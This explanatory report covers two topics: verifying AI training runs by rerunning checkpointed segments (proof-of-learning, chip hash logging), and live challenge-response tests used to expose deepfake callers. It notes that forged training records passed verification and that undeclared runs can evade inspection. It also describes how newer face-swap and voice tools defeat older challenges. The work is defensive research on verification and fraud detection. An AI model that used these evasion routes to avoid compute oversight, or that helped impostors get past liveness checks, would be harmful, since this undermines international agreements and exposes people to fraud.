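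Even with a tolerance of just under half, the check should catch most ways to save money, because they affect nearly every block. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model, for example, gets almost every block wrong. It is harder to catch a provider that skips work whose effect is smaller than the rounding error. Song estimates that, with very long texts, this could save between 34% and 55% of the computation if the proof covers only the outputs of each block. Recording one further quantity would reduce the saving to between 19% and 37%.

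### Rerunning parts of a training run

The methods described so far for checking a computation all start from a published commitment to the weights, which doesn't show how the developer trained them. Governments might want to know this too, because an international agreement could limit the computing power used in a training run or forbid certain kinds of training, and each country would want evidence that the others were complying.

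In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme called proof-of-learning, in which a developer backs up its account of a training run with saved copies of the model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to the verification of rules on large training runs. In outline, it works like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights. These saved copies are called checkpoints. It also records the data, code, settings and random numbers it used between them.
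2. It commits to each checkpoint and to these records as training proceeds, so that it can't rewrite the history later.
3. Afterwards, inspectors choose segments at random.
4. They load the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeat the training with the recorded data, and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end.

If a training run lasts 100 days and the developer divides it into 1,000 segments of 2.4 hours, rerunning 60 of them at random would keep a cluster of the same size busy for six days. As with the invoices, this would probably expose a developer that had falsified 5% of the segments, but not one that had falsified a single segment. Inspectors should always check the beginning of the run too, because a developer could start from a model it had secretly trained.

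Rounding also causes trouble here, because the same training steps can give slightly different weights on different chips, and the differences can grow from one step to the next. Inspectors therefore have to accept a close match, which leaves leeway that a forger can exploit. After proof-of-learning was published, other researchers forged records that passed its checks with much less work than the training would have taken. Software that forces every chip to round in the same way would remove most of this leeway, but it would usually slow the computation.

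A successful rerun shows that training on the recorded data turns one checkpoint into the next. Inspectors still have to examine the data to check whether the agreement allows it, and a small amount of harmful material is easy to overlook among trillions of words. Newer kinds of training are harder to rerun because models learn partly from using tools and websites that may respond differently the next day. Inspectors can reproduce the weight changes from a log of those responses, but they have to trust the log or check it some other way.

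The most serious limitation is that inspectors can rerun only what the developer has declared. A country could submit a flawless record of one training run and conduct another in secret. Shavit's proposal addresses this by having the chips store occasional hashes of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the owner to match each hash to a declared run. This requires a reliable count of the chips in each country and hardware that the owner can't tamper with.

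Inspectors would also need access to weights, data and code that companies and governments guard closely. The reruns would probably have to take place in a secure facility that both sides trust, and the inspectors would learn little more than the result. Full cryptographic proofs could in principle avoid exposing this material, but they are far too slow for large models. If proving a training run had the same overhead as Solberg's proofs for answers, a 100-day run would take more than 11 years on the same hardware.

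Rerunning segments of a training run is still limited to research and small demonstrations. A cooperative developer could let an auditor repeat parts of a declared run today, especially on identical chips. No one has publicly demonstrated the method on a frontier training run against a developer trying to cheat, and the chip logging and secure facilities that an international agreement would need are still proposals.

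## Live challenges against deepfake callers

Anyone who joins a phone or video call implicitly claims to be a real person, present now, whose face or voice is their own. A deepfake, AI-generated media that imitates a real person, can make that claim false. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) recounts a June 2022 FBI warning that criminals were using live deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs.

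The impostor in a deepfake call is usually a live person. Software replaces their face or voice with somebody else's as they move and speak, so confirming that a human is on the line isn't enough to verify the caller's identity.

### Why passive detection falls behind

A passive detector looks for flaws in the video or sound, such as a faint seam around the face, but these flaws vary from one generator to the next. In *Shaking the Fake*, Xie and Luo (2024) ran six existing detectors on the output of five face-swapping tools. The detector with the highest average accuracy was right 96.4% of the time on one tool and 81.5% on another. It did no better than guessing on the videos that Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) collected for *GOTCHA*, in which people performed unusual actions.

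The flaws are also becoming rarer. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) notes that modern voice conversion preserves a speaker's natural rhythm and tone. Yasur and colleagues add that the compression in ordinary calls can erase the subtler traces. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) conclude in *Discussion Paper* that people can no longer trust a call based on its content alone.

A live challenge makes a convincing deepfake harder to produce. Someone who fakes a recording can make many versions and publish the best one. On a call, the generator gets one attempt at each moment, and the caller may have to do something that the generator's training data did not include. Mirsky argues that this keeps the advantage with the defender, who can add a new task more easily than an attacker can train a generator to handle every possible task. However, most of these systems still use a passive detector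 to judge the response, so they depend on the detector keeping up with improvements in generators.

### Five designs from 2022 to 2024

Several of the designs take their names from the CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out automated programs. Older CAPTCHAs asked visitors to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights, because software could not. Image-recognition models can now do both, so a correct answer is no longer good evidence that the visitor is human. An earlier system for video calls, rtCAPTCHA, had the caller read distorted text aloud. Yasur and colleagues point out that an impostor can read it through a live voice converter.

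Their own system, D-CAPTCHA, tests what AI can create instead of what it can recognise:

1. The caller states their name, and the system keeps the recording.
2. The system draws a task at random, such as humming a particular tune, and plays the instructions.
3. The caller has to start within about a second of a tone.
4. One model checks whether the response sounds realistic, another whether it contains the task, and a third whether the voice matches the first recording.
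5. If the response passes every check, the person receiving the call hears the recorded name and decides whether to accept.

Both checks are needed because a caller could otherwise pass without doing the task, or an impostor could switch off the converter and perform it in their own voice. The identity check worked less well on humming and coughing, which reveal little about who is making the sound.

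*GOTCHA* applied live challenges to video, using eight, including turning the head, pressing a finger into the cheek and covering the face with a hand. Face-swapping software has to locate the face in every frame, and a hand in front of it disrupted the tools of the time. In some fakes, the hand vanished behind the face. For phone calls, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 tasks, such as whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth and talking over music.

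Two other designs only require the caller to keep fairly still. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing*, displayed a shape on the caller's screen and looked for its reflection in the caller's eyes. They estimate that when a shape fills most of a laptop screen's height and is seen from 30 centimetres, its reflection covers only about 256 pixels of the camera image.

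Xie and Luo's SFake makes the caller's phone vibrate in a random on-off pattern. This moves the camera by about a thousandth of a millimetre and slightly blurs the picture in the same pattern. A real face shows this pattern of blur, but the swapped faces in their tests did not.

All five studies predate 2025 and tested generators that are now out of date, so their results are history:

| Method | Date | Tested on | Result |
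|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reflection | October 2022 | Two people | Shape visible in real eyes and missing from fakes |
| GOTCHA | October 2022, revised 2024 | 47 people, 56,247 videos | AUROC of 0.89 for human judges, 0.80 for software |
| D-CAPTCHA | January 2023 | 20 speakers, nine tasks | 89% to 100% of fakes caught, up to 2.3% false alarms |
| PITCH | February 2024 | 100 speakers, 1.6 million fakes | AUROC of 0.89 on the ten best tasks, 0.56 on ordinary speech |
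| SFake | September 2024 | 15 people, eight phones | 95.2% to 98.8% accuracy |

An AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, does not correspond to a single false-alarm rate. In GOTCHA, human judges were right 81.2% of the time at the paper's chosen threshold.

Some of these figures overstate how well the methods work. The PITCH team picked its ten best tasks using the same recordings on which it reports their success, and the average over all the tasks was 0.74. Xie and Luo cut ten four-second clips from each 20-second video, so the clips must overlap. They then chose their training clips at random, which means the classifier was probably trained on parts of the test footage.

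In D-CAPTCHA, the best passive detector caught 66% of fakes in ordinary speech, with about 1% false alarms. The tasks did not make every fake sound less realistic. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.95 on ordinary speech to 0.98 when the caller talked while clapping, but fell to 0.83 when the caller coughed. Much of the system's advantage therefore seems to come from checking that the caller did the task in the same voice.

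### How the challenges aged

Covering the face with a hand was the strongest challenge in GOTCHA. On a scale where 100% is complete failure, the average score of the fakes rose from 13% with no task to 91%. Firc and colleagues tried similar challenges in October 2026 against two widely available tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions, a third of them genuine and a third with each tool. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine tasks in random order. A passive detector that had not been trained on either tool then scored the video. The table gives its AUROC:

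| What the caller did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Changed expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Did two of these at once | 0.93 | 0.87 |

FaceFusion was harder to detect when the caller covered their face than when they sat still. The researchers had turned on an option that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swap, which addresses the weakness GOTCHA had relied on. They did not repeat the test with the option off, so they can't be certain it made the difference. The effect of covering the face was also the only statistically clear change from sitting still, and the researchers did not correct for making eight comparisons.

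Within about a year, six of D-CAPTCHA's nine voice tasks no longer worked well against the newer voice converter used in PITCH. The AUROC was 0.51 for clapping and 0.54 for coughing. PITCH and D-CAPTCHA scored the fakes differently, so the converter may not account for the whole change.

Speaking in a high voice still exposed the newer converter fairly well (0.86), but speaking in a low voice did not (0.65). PITCH attributes this to a shortage of high voices in the training data, which a developer could fix with more recordings. PITCH still predicts that some audio challenge will always work, because generators do not simulate the physics of speech. This reason is unconvincing, because a generator can learn what whispering sounds like from enough examples without modeling the throat.

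Attacks have also become easier to prepare. The most realistic face-swapping method in GOTCHA typically needed about 4,000 varied images of the target and up to a week of training. In 2026, Firc and colleagues supplied FaceFusion with four photographs.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) still suggests asking callers to turn their head or blink at random moments, which is hard to fake with a static deepfake video. A live face swap copies the impostor's own movements, so it can turn and blink on request. The request helps only if the movement produces flaws that a detector can find.

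A varied series of tasks may make deepfake callers easier to detect. When Firc and colleagues averaged the detector's scores over all the tasks in a session, the AUROC was 0.988, compared with 0.878 for two seconds of sitting still. Some of this gain may come from having more video, because the volunteers spent longer on the tasks than they did sitting still.

Delay is another clue that a caller may be using a deepfake. Genuine callers took a median of 3.1 seconds to satisfy the system, compared with 3.6 seconds for callers using FaceFusion and 4.0 for those using DeepFaceLive. Average delay alone separated genuine sessions from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Delay was most useful when callers covered part of their face, the task in which the image was least useful for detecting fakes. A slow connection or an old computer could delay a genuine caller just as much, so Firc and colleagues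 advise each service to set its own limits.

Faster generators will weaken this clue too. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) calculates how well an eye-response test would detect a deepfake that adds a given delay. At 25 milliseconds, the AUROC is 0.72 after one round and 0.97 after ten. At zero delay, extra rounds do not help. The calculation assumes that the delay varies independently between rounds, so it may overstate the benefit of repetition against a consistently fast generator.

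Screen reflections have the same limitation. Guo and colleagues recommend changing the pattern on the screen unpredictably so that an attacker can't add its reflection to the fake beforehand. But software that could read the pattern and draw it in the fake face's eyes quickly enough would still pass.

These challenges all rely on something that generators currently do badly, so a service that uses them has to keep testing them against new tools and drop any challenge that no longer works. In the sumcheck protocol, by contrast, a more capable prover has no better chance of passing with a false claim.

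### Liveness checks in identity systems

Banks and other companies use liveness checks when customers open accounts online. An active check gives the customer a task, such as turning their head, and a passive check does not. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test these systems and report two error rates, the share of attacks the system accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects.

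Firc and colleagues' complete system accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rates could be much higher or lower. If one applicant in 1,000 were an impostor, a bank with these error rates would turn away about 114 genuine applicants for every impostor it stopped. That ratio understates the burden, because the researchers left out sessions in which the person ran out of time.

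ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which somebody holds a photograph, a mask or a screen up to a camera. Live deepfakes usually reach the call through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a webcam. The standard does not cover video injected this way, so a product can do well under it and still accept such video. Firc and colleagues cite earlier research in which injected video defeated commercial systems, including some whose makers advertised an active test.

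Passive checks are less of a burden than active ones and can run for the whole call. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have added continuous fraud detection to live conversations. The extra effort of an active check is often small. A spoken task in PITCH took about six seconds, and most participants said they were willing to do each of the ten best tasks.

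Genuine callers can fail a challenge even when they try to complete it. Listeners in the PITCH study judged that genuine speakers had performed the task properly in only 86% of recordings, and in 43% when the task was to speak while holding their nose. Someone with a speech impediment, a stiff neck or the use of only one hand may be unable to do what the system asks, and a blind caller can't follow instructions on a screen. Mittal and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds for people with speech impediments. But an impostor could then claim to have one, so a different kind of check would be safer than a more lenient version of the same check.

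Having staff make the decision does not necessarily help either. On a balanced set of difficult recordings, people in the PITCH study were right 72.6% of the time by themselves and 79.4% after they saw the software's verdict. Accuracy reached 84.5% when the software could overrule people who were less confident than it was, and 87.7% when the software decided alone.

### Checks that do not depend on appearance

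The simplest alternative is to hang up and call back. The number has to come from the company directory or the recipient's own address book, because an impostor would supply a number they control. Even an impostor with a perfect copy of someone's voice can't answer that person's phone unless they have taken over the number. Calling back also takes time, and a fraudster will try to prevent it by making the request sound urgent.

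People who know each other can also agree on a password or ask about something that only the real person would know. A password can leak, and anyone who hears it on a call can use it later. Personal questions are weaker still if the answers are on social media. PITCH describes calling back and personal questions as adequate for many family scams, but not for banks and insurers that handle huge numbers of calls, often from people they have never met.

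Cryptography removes the need to say the secret aloud. A company could check its staff like this:

1. When an employee joins, the company verifies their identity in person. Their phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and the company stores the matching public key.
2. During a call, the company's software sends the phone a new random number.
3. The employee unlocks the phone, which uses the private key to sign the number.
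4. The software checks the signature against the public key.

Replaying an old reply does not work, just as it did not in the early login protocols. A better face or voice generator does not help either, because the impostor would need the phone or a way to forge the signature. Some signature methods rely on the elliptic-curve problem for which researchers recently found a faster algorithm, but companies can replace a method that becomes unsafe.

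Commercial versions for video calls have begun to appear. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened its service for Zoom to business customers in October 2026. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, then issues a digital ID. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World also offers banks liveness checks combined with cryptographic credentials. Some of the first firms lined up to try the Zoom service had bought World's digital token, either directly or through their cryptocurrency arms, so their interest is weak evidence of the service's quality.

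Proof that the caller is human would not have stopped the fake chief financial officer, because a human was presumably behind the deepfake. The credential has to belong to the person the caller claims to be. The software also has to tie the signature to the current call and show the signer what they are confirming. Otherwise an impostor could start a call, forward the request to the real employee and persuade them to approve it.

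A valid signature shows that the right phone took part, but somebody else may be holding it or forcing its owner to cooperate. An employee who loses the phone may also have to call the help desk for a new key, and the help desk must then verify the caller without the old one. If it relies on a familiar face or voice, an impostor can use a deepfake to request the key, so replacing a key should require a visit in person or confirmation from a colleague who calls the employee back on a known number.
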